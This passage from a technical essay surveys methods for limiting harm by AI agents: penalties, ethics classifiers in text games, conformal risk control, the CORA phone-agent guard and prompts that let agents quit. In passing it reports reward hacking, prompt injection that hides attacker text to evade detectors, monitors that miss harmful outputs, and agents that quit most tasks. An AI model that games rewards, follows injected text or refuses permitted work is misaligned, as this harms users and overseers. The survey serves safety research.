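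*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find λ without retraining the model. The method samples several replies to each of a small set of prompts, scores them for reward and cost, and searches for the λ that brings the average cost down to the limit. The search is quick because the average cost never rises as λ increases. If the limit is 0.05, and λ = 8 gives an average cost of 0.09 while λ = 16 gives 0.02, the next value to try is 12. Once λ is chosen, the model writes several replies to each prompt and returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. The results came close to those of methods that retrain the model.

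Here the designer needs to know less about how bad each mistake would be, but more about the cases the agent will meet. If the calibration prompts differ from real requests, λ may be wrong. The limit also applies only to the average, so an agent can stay within it despite one disastrous deletion if 99 other clear-outs are harmless. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that researchers settle for the average because keeping every possible response under the limit is hard with neural networks.

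### A conscience for text adventures

The *Jiminy Cricket* experiments of 2021 compared hard and soft penalties directly. Hendrycks and colleagues annotated the source code of 25 text adventure games, over 400,000 lines. They rated each harmful action's severity from 1 to 3, with theft rated 2 and murder 3. An agent's immorality is the total severity of the harm it does to others in one run, and its completion is the share of the available game score it earns.

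The games tempt an agent to behave badly. In walkthroughs written by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned a reward were immoral.

In the basic agent, a small language model suggested actions and a second network learned their Q values. The conscience was a classifier trained on the commonsense part of the ETHICS dataset. It took each action, phrased as a sentence beginning with "I", and returned a score. The hard penalty subtracted 10 from Q when the score passed 0.39, a threshold that would flag 10% of the harmless actions in a test set from the games. The soft penalty subtracted 10 times the score. Reward shaping subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each flagged action. Other runs used perfect labels, taken from the annotations.

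| Method | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Soft penalty | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Reward shaping | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Hard penalty | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward shaping, perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Hard penalty, perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The hard penalty cut immorality by 39% while barely reducing completion. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which doesn't match its figures.) The soft penalty did worse on both measures. But better labels helped far more than a better formula. With perfect labels, an agent under the hard penalty took only the immoral actions it could not avoid.

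The conscience reduced completion only slightly, but these agents all earned less than 4% of the available score. The experts, who finished the games, had an average immorality of 14.12, so some of the later progress seems to require bad behaviour. A conscience might therefore reduce a more capable agent's completion much more.

### Why the threshold won

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the soft penalty's poor performance to noise in the classifier's scores. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.725 on actions from the games, so many of the differences between scores were meaningless, but the soft penalty acted on all of them.

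The agents picked actions at random, with probabilities proportional to e^Q. Suppose two harmless actions have equal Q values and the classifier scores them 0.05 and 0.30. The soft penalty lowers the second action's Q value by 2.5 more than the first's, which makes the second about 12 times less likely. If the second action is needed to solve a puzzle, the agent may never learn that. The hard penalty treats both actions alike, since both scores are below the 0.39 threshold.

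The soft penalty was also weaker against immoral actions. If an immoral action scores 0.5 and a harmless one scores 0.1, the hard penalty separates them by 10 points, which makes the immoral action about 22,000 times less likely when their Q values are equal. The soft penalty separates them by 4 points, which makes it about 55 times less likely. Raising the weight would have strengthened the soft penalty but also amplified the noise.

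The result doesn't contradict the theory, because the scores weren't true probabilities and the weight of 10 didn't represent any actual harm. Hendrycks and colleagues used raw scores and the same weight throughout, so the experiment can't show how a soft penalty would perform with recalibrated scores and a weight chosen for it. For an office assistant with a poorly tested classifier, a threshold seems the safer start. Once the charity has calibrated scores and rough estimates of the harm from each kind of action, the soft penalty makes better use of them.

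Severity complicates the comparison further. Another classifier, trained to judge how pleasant a situation is, did worse than the main classifier on overall immorality, at 2.44, but better on acts of the highest severity, at 0.040 against 0.054. A designer who gives the most severe acts far more weight than minor ones might prefer it.

### Steering an agent after training

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark published in 2023, extends this work to 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of choices. Its labels cover violations such as deception, killing and stealing, along with the pursuit of power and harm to other characters' well-being. Its artificial conscience uses the hard formula, with separate weights for immorality, lost well-being and power. The penalty applies while the agent learns the game.

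Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tried adding the conscience afterwards. They trained agents on ten of the games to earn as many points as possible, and trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation. When the agent has to choose, their method turns its Q values into one set of probabilities and the classifier's outputs into another, then mixes them:

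probability of action = (1 − α) × probability from Q + α × probability from classifier

With α = 0 the agent chooses actions only to earn points, and with α = 1 it chooses them only by the classifier's output. The results give points as a percentage of the maximum, and 100 violations matches an agent that chooses at random.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.98 | 100 |
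| Trained for points | 29.67 | 162 |
| Same agent, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Same agent, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Same agent, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.65 | 106 |

At half weight, the classifier reduced violations to the random agent's level but also cut the score by nearly half. The agent trained with a conscience had only slightly more violations and scored 27.65 points. The difference is clearer at α = 0.2, where the agent steered after training had as many violations as the one trained with a conscience but scored 8 points fewer.

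This is probably because an agent trained with the penalty can learn another route to the points, while mixing in the classifier after training only interrupts the route the agent already knows. At α = 0.2, the agent makes an average of one choice in five using the classifier's probabilities, without regard for points, and a single odd choice can close off a storyline.

Total violations understate what the method can do because each run targeted only one kind of violation and the totals are averages over those runs. When Mujtaba and colleagues targeted deception at half weight, deception fell from 142 to 79, compared with 98 for the agent trained with a conscience. An operator can also change the target without retraining the agent. With only ten games, the differences for stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant.

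The classifiers raised many false alarms. Mujtaba and colleagues trained them on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, although violations are rare in the games. The killing classifier caught 94% of killings, but only about one in nine of its flags was right, judging by its F1 score of 20%. The researchers accept this because a false alarm in a game only makes the agent more cautious. In an office, a classifier like that would block a lot of ordinary work.

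### When every option is bad

Mujtaba and colleagues use the softmax function to turn the classifier's outputs into probabilities. For each action, the function raises e to the power of minus the output, then divides by the sum of these values for all the actions so that the probabilities add up to one. Because of that division, only the differences between the actions' outputs affect the probabilities.

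Suppose the classifier outputs the log-odds of harm for each of three actions. In one scene the outputs are −4, −3 and −2, so the chances of harm are about 2%, 5% and 12%. In another they are 2, 3 and 4, or about 88%, 95% and 98%. The softmax gives the actions the same probabilities in both scenes, 67%, 24% and 9%. In the second scene, the agent will most likely take an action that has an 88% chance of being harmful, and you can't tell this from the softmax probabilities.

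Correcting the classifier for a lower base rate wouldn't help, because the correction shifts every log-odds value by the same amount and the softmax cancels the shift. A hard penalty has a similar weakness. If all the actions lose 1,000 points, their order stays the same, and the agent takes the one with the highest reward, which could easily be the most harmful.

In some MACHIAVELLI scenes, every available action is a violation, and the game forces the player to choose one. An office assistant can usually stop. The designer should therefore include "do nothing" and "ask the manager" in the list of actions, each with its own penalty, and keep the classifier's absolute scores rather than rely on the softmax alone. A shield, which deletes flagged actions from the list, also works only if an acceptable action remains.

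### Penalties that grow with uncertainty

The size of a penalty can also depend on how much the models in an ensemble disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to measure the uncertainty of reward models, which rate how good a response is.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three existing ways to combine the ratings come from one formula:

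adjusted reward = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

where r is a model's rating and β sets how cautious the agent is. When β is very large, this is the plain average of the ratings. As β approaches zero, it becomes the lowest rating. If the ratings follow a bell curve, it is exactly

average − variance / (2β)

Suppose ten models rate deleting the donor records. Eight give it +10 and two give it −10, so the average is 6 and the variance is 64. All ten rate archiving at +4. The assistant would delete the records if it used the plain average. With β = 8, the score for deletion falls to 6 − 64/16 = 2, so the assistant would archive them instead.

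The bell-curve version can penalise an action too heavily. With β = 1, it gives the deletion 6 − 32 = −26, far below the lowest rating from any model, while the full formula gives about −8.4. Small ensembles also give unreliable variance estimates, and Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71% with five models. If all the models make the same mistake, it is not penalised.

It isn't obvious that an agent should penalise uncertainty at all. If the average probability of harm is accurate and harms add up, a 10% risk should count the same whether or not the models agree on it. The extra penalty makes more sense when the agent searches through many actions, since the search tends to select those that some of the models overrate, or when the average is doubtful, as with an unfamiliar command. Otherwise, the penalty may just count the same risk twice.

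*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards when people disagree, as well as when models do. With this discount, agents in small grid worlds exploited faulty rewards up to 93.6% less often. The annotators were simulated, and the method assumes that rewards are most wrong where disagreement is greatest. It also treats a dispute about values like a gap in the training data, although the charity would handle the two differently.

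A limit on harm can also account for uncertainty. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a model so that its average harm score plus a multiple of the standard deviation stays below the limit. They then test the model on separate prompts, and if it fails, their algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The margin protects against misjudging the average from too few prompts, but neither the training nor the test would catch an error in the model that assigns the harm scores.

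### Penalising only the harm an agent causes

All of these penalties depend on how likely or how bad a harm is, but people also care whether the agent caused it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer the first because it doesn't kill anyone who would have lived without it.

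To capture this, Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, or zero if they would not have been. An agent then maximises the harm-penalised utility:

utility − λ × expected harm

The first treatment has an expected harm of zero. The second has an expected harm of 0.1, since it kills 20% of patients and half of those would have lived without it. If survival counts as 1 and λ is 1, the treatments are worth 0.8 and 0.7. The first is better for any positive λ.

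This differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. One that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, and may shrink or cancel the investment, because it counts market swings against itself. One that penalises harm never lowers her expected return. Depending on λ, it either multiplies the investment or makes the clever trade.

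Richens and colleagues also applied the idea to a model of how patients respond to different doses of the drug aripiprazole. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

Nobody sees the same patient's outcomes under two different treatments, so an agent needs a causal model to estimate what would have happened otherwise. A classifier's score can't replace that model. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) had to assume how strongly a patient's outcomes under two treatments are correlated, because this can't be estimated from the data. The paper tested a penalty on the harm rate, meaning how often a treatment leaves patients worse off than the default would, using records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. Without a penalty, the average outcome was 6.06 and the harm rate was 27%. With a penalty weight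 of 5 and an assumed correlation of zero, the average outcome was 5.11 and the harm rate was 8%. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 raised that harm rate to 11%, so the penalty still helped, but the exact harm rate depended on the assumed correlation.

The choice of default matters at least as much. If the charity's default is to leave the records alone, leaving them can never count as harm, even if the charity had promised to erase them. Leaving them could count as a serious harm if the default is instead to keep the charity's promises.

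Changing the default from one comparison to the next can also make an agent's choices circular. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a case with three ways of handling tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics leave at most half of the patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones would. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds worse off than no treatment would. A clinic that made each new treatment its standard would approve both switches and end up with a treatment it would have rejected at the start.

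Sawant and Stensrud conclude that designers should compare expected utilities instead, which can't produce such a circle. A less drastic remedy is to use the same default for all comparisons. Each action then has a single harm-penalised value, so the actions can be ranked. The charity would have to choose that default before the assistant starts work and apply it to deleting the records, archiving them and leaving them alone.

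## Abstaining under a fixed limit on harm

A penalty lets an agent trade harm for benefit, so a large enough reward can outweigh any bad score. The charity's trustees may prefer a fixed limit, with at most 1% of the assistant's proposed actions ending in harm, whatever the benefit. The assistant carries out only the actions its classifier scores low enough and abstains from the rest. Nobody has to set a penalty for a wrongful deletion, and the scores don't have to be true probabilities. But the charity needs labelled cases, and it has to know exactly what the 1% is a percentage of.

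### Risk and coverage

Selective prediction means letting a model decide only the cases it is confident enough about. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, traces the idea from Chow's 1970 rule to Geifman and El-Yaniv, who applied it to neural networks and added a statistical guarantee. Each confidence threshold has a coverage, the share of cases the system decides by itself, and a selective risk, the share of those decisions that are wrong.

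Suppose the charity labels 999 past proposals, of which 60 were harmful, and works out what the assistant would have done at five thresholds:

| Execute if the score is at most | Actions executed | Coverage | Harmful actions executed | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 50% | 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.10 | 700 | 70% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.20 | 850 | 85% | 9 | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | 950 | 95% | 28 | 2.9% |
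| 1.00 | 999 | 100% | 60 | 6.0% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. Changing the threshold moves the assistant along the curve, but only a classifier that ranks actions better can lower it. If the assistant executes nothing, its selective risk is undefined, and Gogulapati reports it that way. Reporting zero instead would make a system that refuses everything look perfect.

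Adding more signals to a score doesn't always improve the curve. Gogulapati trained an image classifier and compared several scores for deciding which of its answers to accept. With a 5% limit on errors, a score based on how evenly the classifier spread its probability over the classes accepted 84.82% of the test images. A combined score that also measured how unusual each image looked accepted 80.61%. The result comes from one classifier on one dataset, but it is a reason to test a novelty detector before adding it to the score.

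### Setting the threshold on labelled cases

A threshold that looks good on 999 past cases will tend to do slightly worse on the next one, because the charity picked it for its results on those cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced a correction for this. For harmful actions, it works as follows:

1. Collect n labelled cases, harmful and harmless, that the classifier did not see in training.
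2. For each possible threshold, count the harmful cases it would let through.
3. Add one to the count and divide by n + 1.
4. Keep the largest threshold for which the result is at most the limit.

With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, the assistant may let nine harmful cases through, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1%. Of the thresholds in the table, 0.20 is the largest that qualifies. With 99 cases, the assistant may let none through, because (0 + 1)/100 is already 1%. With fewer than 99, no threshold qualifies and the assistant can't act.

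To see why the extra one is enough, suppose the charity also had the next case's label, making 1,000 in all. It could then pick the highest threshold that lets at most ten harmful cases through. If the next case comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of those ten is at most 1%. The charity doesn't have that label, so it assumes the worst, that the next case is harmful and gets through. The threshold it picks is therefore never higher than the one it would have picked with the label.

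The argument assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but it doesn't require good scores. Poor scores reduce how much the agent can do. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found this with tool calls that attackers had tried to manipulate, using a 2% limit on manipulated recipients, accounts and similar fields. A score with an AUROC of 0.93 and one with 0.71 both kept violations at or below 0.3%. When the attackers hid their text and the AUROC fell to 0.39, the method still met the limit, but only by blocking or changing 84% of the harmless fields.

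Raising the threshold must also never reduce the harm, which is true as long as only the actions the agent executes cause harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this requirement, the average harm can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

### On average or with high probability

The 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 cases that the charity might have collected, so the true rate for the set it has may be higher. If harmful actions rarely share the same score, the true rate will exceed 1% for about 46% of such sets, usually by a few tenths of a percentage point. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw the same pattern when they set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that an image model misses and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the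 splits must have exceeded the limit.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a stricter method, which computes an upper confidence bound on the true rate of harm at each threshold and keeps the largest threshold whose bound is within the limit. At 95% confidence, at most one calibration set in 20 leads to a threshold that breaks the limit. The charity could let only four harmful cases through instead of nine, so its threshold would drop to 0.10 and its coverage from 85% to 70%. The smallest usable calibration set grows from 99 cases to 299, because with a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no harm in 299 cases is 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

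The stricter method seems right for permanent deletions, if the charity can find enough labelled cases. Gogulapati had too few with 250 labelled images. Under a 5% limit, Gogulapati could not certify any threshold for either of the two scores that used the unusualness measure, partly because the bound also had to allow for the 315 rules being compared.

Schirmer and colleagues used the same methods in their main experiments to limit false alarms instead of misses. They monitored language models as they solved mathematics problems and talked to users, and raised an alarm when a safety score fell below the threshold. The share of bad outputs caught depended on the score used. It was close to 100% with a checker trained for one collection of harmful text, but stayed below 80% when Llama Guard scored conversations with people who were trying to provoke harm. In the mathematics test, with a 30%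 limit on false alarms, a dedicated checker caught over 90% of a small model's wrong solutions, while a score based on the model's own word probabilities caught about half. Because limiting false alarms does not limit misses, an operator still has to measure the misses.

### CORA, a guard for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. The first of its two models, the Guardian, reads the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and returns a risk score from 0 to 1. If the score does not exceed a calibrated threshold, the phone executes the action.

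Otherwise the second model, the Diagnostician, writes a short explanation and asks the user to confirm, tells the agent to reconsider, or aborts the task. In training, the right response is to abort if the user's request is harmful, to ask for confirmation if text on the screen is meant to redirect the agent, and to tell the agent to reconsider if it has made a mistake. Both models receive the user's goal separately from everything on the screen, which they must treat as untrusted. Feng and colleagues call this Goal-Lock.

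Their benchmark, Phone-Harm, has 150 tasks in which harm can occur and 150 ordinary ones. These are some of the results on the harmful set:

| Agent | Harmful steps executed, as a share of all steps | Harmful steps, as a share of executed steps | Steps executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM alone | 3.58% | 6.42% | 44.44% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37% | 22.59% | 47.47% |
| AutoGLM with a language model as critic | 4.30% | 7.97% | 46.46% |
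| GPT-5 alone | 0.40% | 0.34% | 37.50% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 5.34% | 79.80% |

CORA executed far more steps than AutoGLM, the phone agent it builds on, and a smaller share of the steps it executed were harmful. But as a share of all steps, including those not executed, its harmful actions were slightly more common. Feng and colleagues call the last column "goal achievement", but their appendix defines it as the share of steps executed, so the column doesn't show that CORA finished more tasks.

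Some of the figures also contradict the paper's definitions. By those definitions, the second column is the first divided by the third, so it can never be smaller than the first, but it is smaller for GPT-5 and the keyword rules. CORA's three numbers roughly agree with each other, but the comparison with the other agents needs checking before anyone relies on it.

CORA rarely interrupted the ordinary tasks, calling the Diagnostician on 0.42% of their steps, compared with 19.23% in the harmful set. On another benchmark, MobileRisk, it caught 76% of the risky cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones. The only direct test of task completion used 20 ordinary AndroidWorld tasks. AutoGLM completed six alone and eight with CORA, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 completed 11.

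Feng and colleagues tested the limit on 1,075 held-out steps. With a 5% limit, the calibration chose a threshold of 0.952, at which the phone executed 89.95% of steps and harmful executions were 2.42% of the total. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, the figures were 89.02% and 1.86%. The calibrated threshold is a slightly more permissive point on the same curve, so the benefit of calibration is that it gives a reason to choose that point. Goal-Lock made a bigger difference. Without it, the calibration had to lower the threshold to 0.378, and harmful executions were still 4.19% of the total.

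One run went over the limit. In a separate test of the Diagnostician, harm at the 0.952 threshold was 5.67%, rising to 8.84% when simple rules replaced the Diagnostician. The phone also executed more steps in these runs, so the excess harm probably came from some actions going ahead after the Guardian had rejected them. The calibration covers only the actions the Guardian lets through. If the charity's assistant can reconsider a rejected deletion and carry it out, the charity has to count those deletions as well.

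The limit also depends on who labels the harm. Phone-Harm's automated judge is a language model instructed, for two of the three kinds of harm, to answer "no" when the evidence is insufficient. With such a judge, a 5% limit would let up to 5% of all proposed actions go ahead and cause harm that the judge recognises, in addition to any harm it misses.

### What the limit covers

Feng and colleagues write that with a 1% limit, on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Their formula guarantees something weaker, because it bounds harmful executed actions as a share of all *proposals*, including those the agent never executed. In the charity's table, the threshold of 0.20 lets through nine harmful actions, which is 0.9% of the 999 proposals but 1.1% of the 850 executed actions.

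The gap between the harm rate across all proposals and the rate among executed ones widens as the agent becomes more cautious. If the assistant executes 100 of 1,000 proposals and ten of those 100 are harmful, it meets the 1% limit even though 10% of its actions were harmful. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) describe the extreme case for object detectors in cars. If the share of frames with any accepted detection is below the limit, the detector meets the limit even when every accepted detection is wrong. Patel and Jung therefore also report how many correct detections a threshold keeps for each limit it meets.

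The charity can't simply put selective risk into the four steps, because selective risk may fall as the threshold rises. If the next 100 actions above the threshold are all harmless, raising the threshold to include them lowers the share of executed actions that are harmful. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to quantities that can rise or fall as the threshold rises, with selective classification as one application. Gogulapati's approach also works. It fixes a list of thresholds in advance and computes a confidence bound on the selective risk of each.

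Some abstention is unavoidable under such a limit, however good the classifier. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If a share μ of cases is harmful and the limit is α, the agent must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. With 10% harmful and a limit of 1%, that is 9.1%. Out of 1,000 proposals, a perfect classifier could stop 91 of the 100 harmful ones and leave nine among the 909 executed.

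The task is harder if the limit has to hold at every moment, not just on average. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tests ten methods this way on a stream of medical exam questions, about 28% of which the model got wrong. Under limits of 20% and 25%, none of the ten could safely answer anything.

A single limit can also hide a rare but serious kind of harm. In the tool calls that Rahman and colleagues studied, about 12% of fields were ones such as the recipient of an email or the account for a payment. If all the violations were in those fields, a 1% overall limit would permit about 8% of those fields to be wrong. In one test with a 10% overall limit, violations were only 2.9% of all fields, but every recipient or account that the attackers targeted got through. For the charity, if deletions are 2% of what the assistant proposes, a 1% limit permits half of the deletions to be wrongful.

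The remedy is to set a separate limit for each kind of action, using labelled cases of that kind. Rahman and colleagues did this and stopped every attack in their main comparison, where 39.7% had succeeded with no defence. When the system rejected every flagged call, the agent completed 9.9% of its tasks, down from 35.1%. Replacing the flagged field with a trusted value, such as the recipient the user had named, raised this to 25.2%. The researchers had only about 91 examples of passwords and similar credentials across all six models, so they had to pool them with other high-risk fields. A limit on the pool doesn't ensure the same limit for credentials alone.

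### Tasks with many steps

A limit of 1% per step is loose for a long task. Over 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. To keep that chance under 1%, the limit per step would have to be about 0.02%, and the charity would need about 5,000 labelled steps to certify any threshold on average.

An agent would need far fewer labels if it treated each complete task as one case. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) calibrates on whole runs this way. Only the runs have to be exchangeable, so a step may depend on anything earlier in the same run. If a run counts as harmful when anything in it goes wrong, 99 labelled runs are enough for a 1% limit, provided the threshold would have prevented every harm in them.

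Runs recorded without blocking don't show what the agent would do after a block, when it might try another route. The simplest solution is to end the run at the first block, because the recording up to that point is accurate for any threshold. If the agent may continue after a block, the charity should collect its calibration runs with blocking switched on.

Monitors that watch a run as it unfolds have a similar advantage, but they can be too slow. Schirmer and colleagues used monitors with a single threshold for the whole sequence and counted an alarm at any step. When the monitors caught a wrong mathematical solution, they did so about halfway through on average. That saves time on a calculation, but an agent halfway through a clear-out may already have made the deletion. *Learn then Bet* (2026) tries to improve such monitors by training them both to control false alarms and to detect failures,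 but an irreversible action still needs a check before it happens.

### When the cases change

Last year's cases support a limit only if this year's actions come from the same source. For a fixed threshold, Rahman and colleagues bound how much a shift can cost:

harm rate in the new setting ≤ limit + total variation distance

The total variation distance is the most that any event's probability differs between the two settings. If the distance is 5%, a 1% limit becomes a 6% limit. The charity will rarely know the distance, so the bound is mostly useful as a warning.

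Patel and Jung set thresholds in one condition and tested them in another. Their system detects cars with laser sensors, and the limit applied to the share of accepted detections that were wrong. Some thresholds set at close range broke the limit at long range, and some set in clear weather broke it in rain. AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank detections, had not fallen in the rain, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. The thresholds that still met the limit did so by rejecting most of the correct detections.

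These results depend on treating each frame as independent, although frames from the same drive look alike. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they had too little data to show that any limit was met. Likewise, 999 deletions from one clear-out are much weaker evidence than 999 from separate requests.

If only the mix of cases has changed, the charity can reweight the old ones. Each case gets a weight equal to its kind's share in the new setting divided by its share in the old one. Suppose 500 of 1,000 labelled cases involve the database and 500 involve email, and a threshold lets through six harmful database actions and one harmful email. The unweighted result is (7 + 1)/1,001, or 0.8%. If 90% of the new work involves the database, a database case has a weight of 1.8 and an email case 0.2. The calculation, which adds the largest weight instead of one, becomes

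(6 × 1.8 + 1 × 0.2 + 1.8) / (1,000 + 1.8) = 1.28%

The threshold now breaks the 1% limit and has to come down.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that reweighting the old cases restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the same input is still as likely to be harmful as before. If the trustees adopt a new retention policy, identical deletions become more or less likely to be wrongful, and no weighting can correct for that. Feng and colleagues reweight by app, using estimated frequencies and capping extreme weights, and don't claim this restores the exact guarantee.

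Recalibrating on newly labelled examples is the more reliable fix. When attackers in Rahman and colleagues' tests stopped leaving their text where the detector could match it, a single threshold set on the old attacks failed to meet the 2% limit. Manipulated values got through in 4.8% of all recipient, account and similar fields on average, and in 60% in the worst case. Separate thresholds recalibrated on the new attacks reduced the average to 0.04%.

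The change may be in the agent itself, because a retrained assistant proposes different actions. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a trusted older version to set how far the new version may depart from it. The charity could then replace the assistant without first letting the new one act freely to see what it does.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, drop the assumption that old and new settings are similar. Their agent learns by imitating an expert. It has recordings of what the expert saw and did in the old setting, but only of what the expert saw in the new one. Many policies fit the old recordings perfectly. The agent follows one of them, uses a small group of the others as validators, and stops the first time any validator would have acted differently.

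The group of validators can be small because of a symmetry. If the expert's policy and 20 validators were all drawn at random from the same pool, the expert would be the first to disagree with the agent at most one time in 21. In all other cases, a validator would stop the agent in time. The expert isn't a random draw, so Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to choose validators that still work. The number of validators doesn't grow with the length of the task.

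For this, the charity would need recordings of staff working in the new database and a set of candidate policies that includes one close to what the staff do. With these, the assistant would rarely stop on familiar work, and in the new database it would do about as well as the staff until it stopped.

### Telling an agent that it may quit

An operator without labelled cases can tell the agent to stop when it is unsure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models in 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. The requests were innocent but left out important information. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

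Each model ran with three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information, unless it could get that information safely. Another language model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, the third prompt raised safety by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03 compared with the first.

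| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit with the third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.29 → 0.40 | 0.64 → 0.79 | 3% |

Merely allowing the agent to quit had a much smaller effect. In the Bitcoin example, an agent with the second prompt noticed that there were two addresses and sent the money to the first one anyway.

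The loss of helpfulness is small partly because of how helpfulness was rated. Under the rating instructions, an agent that quits a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification gets 2 points out of 3, and reckless completion counts as unhelpful. Claude 4 Sonnet could therefore quit nearly three quarters of its tasks and keep its score, although the user would have far fewer finished tasks. The average also includes open models that rarely quit and mostly became slightly more helpful. For the six proprietary models alone, helpfulness fell by about 0.10.

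All the scenarios were risky by design, so the study can't show how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work. GPT-5 was already much safer than the other models without the prompt about quitting, and the prompt helped it less. The benefit may be even smaller for current models. The prompt takes almost no effort to add, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on harm, so the charity would have to measure how often its assistant still goes wrong.

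### When stopping does harm

All these methods treat stopping as safe, which is usually true for the donor records if the assistant stops before it begins. But suppose the manager asks it to move the charity to a new donations system, and a score crosses the threshold when it has redirected the website's donation form and is about to transfer the regular payments. If it stops there, the payments may fail and nobody may notice until the end of the month.

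Patel and Jung describe the same danger in driving, where the planning software receives no information about a car if the system rejects a correct detection of it. Goel and colleagues compare their agent to a self-driving car that pulls over safely in a blizzard, but their formula counts only the harm done before stopping, so it would rate a car that stopped in the middle of a motorway just as highly.

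The charity could also count harm caused by stopping, but this undermines the calibration because a higher threshold would then cause more wrongful actions and fewer harmful stops, so total harm could rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues fix this by replacing the harm at each threshold with the worst harm at that threshold or any more cautious one. The fix still requires harm to be within the limit at the most cautious setting, where the assistant always stops.

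The charity can more easily change where the assistant can stop. It can have the assistant check the whole migration before the first step, and divide the work into stages that each leave a working system. If a score is high during a stage, the assistant should alert the manager and take no irreversible step, but it shouldn't abandon the work while the donation form points to one system and the payments are still in the other.

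## Handing the decision to a person

Alerting the manager helps only if the manager is likely to decide better than the assistant would. The earlier calculation included a 2-point penalty for asking and the assumption that a reliable person would then give the right answer. But reviewers overlook things, especially late in a long session or when the request omits important information, so the assistant needs to estimate the person's errors as well as its own.

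### Learning to defer

Researchers call this problem learning to defer. A model can decide each case or pass it to a person, and the system learns which cases to pass on. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the usual loss for a single case:

loss = (1 − r) × [the model is wrong] + r × [the person is wrong]

Here r is 1 if the system defers and 0 if the model decides. Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and as 0 otherwise. The average loss is lowest when the system defers if

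probability that the person is right ≥ probability that the model's best answer is right

Chow's 1970 rule, which hands a person every case where the classifier's confidence is below a fixed threshold, fits the same formula. According to *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023), the rule amounts to assuming that the person is equally accurate on every case.

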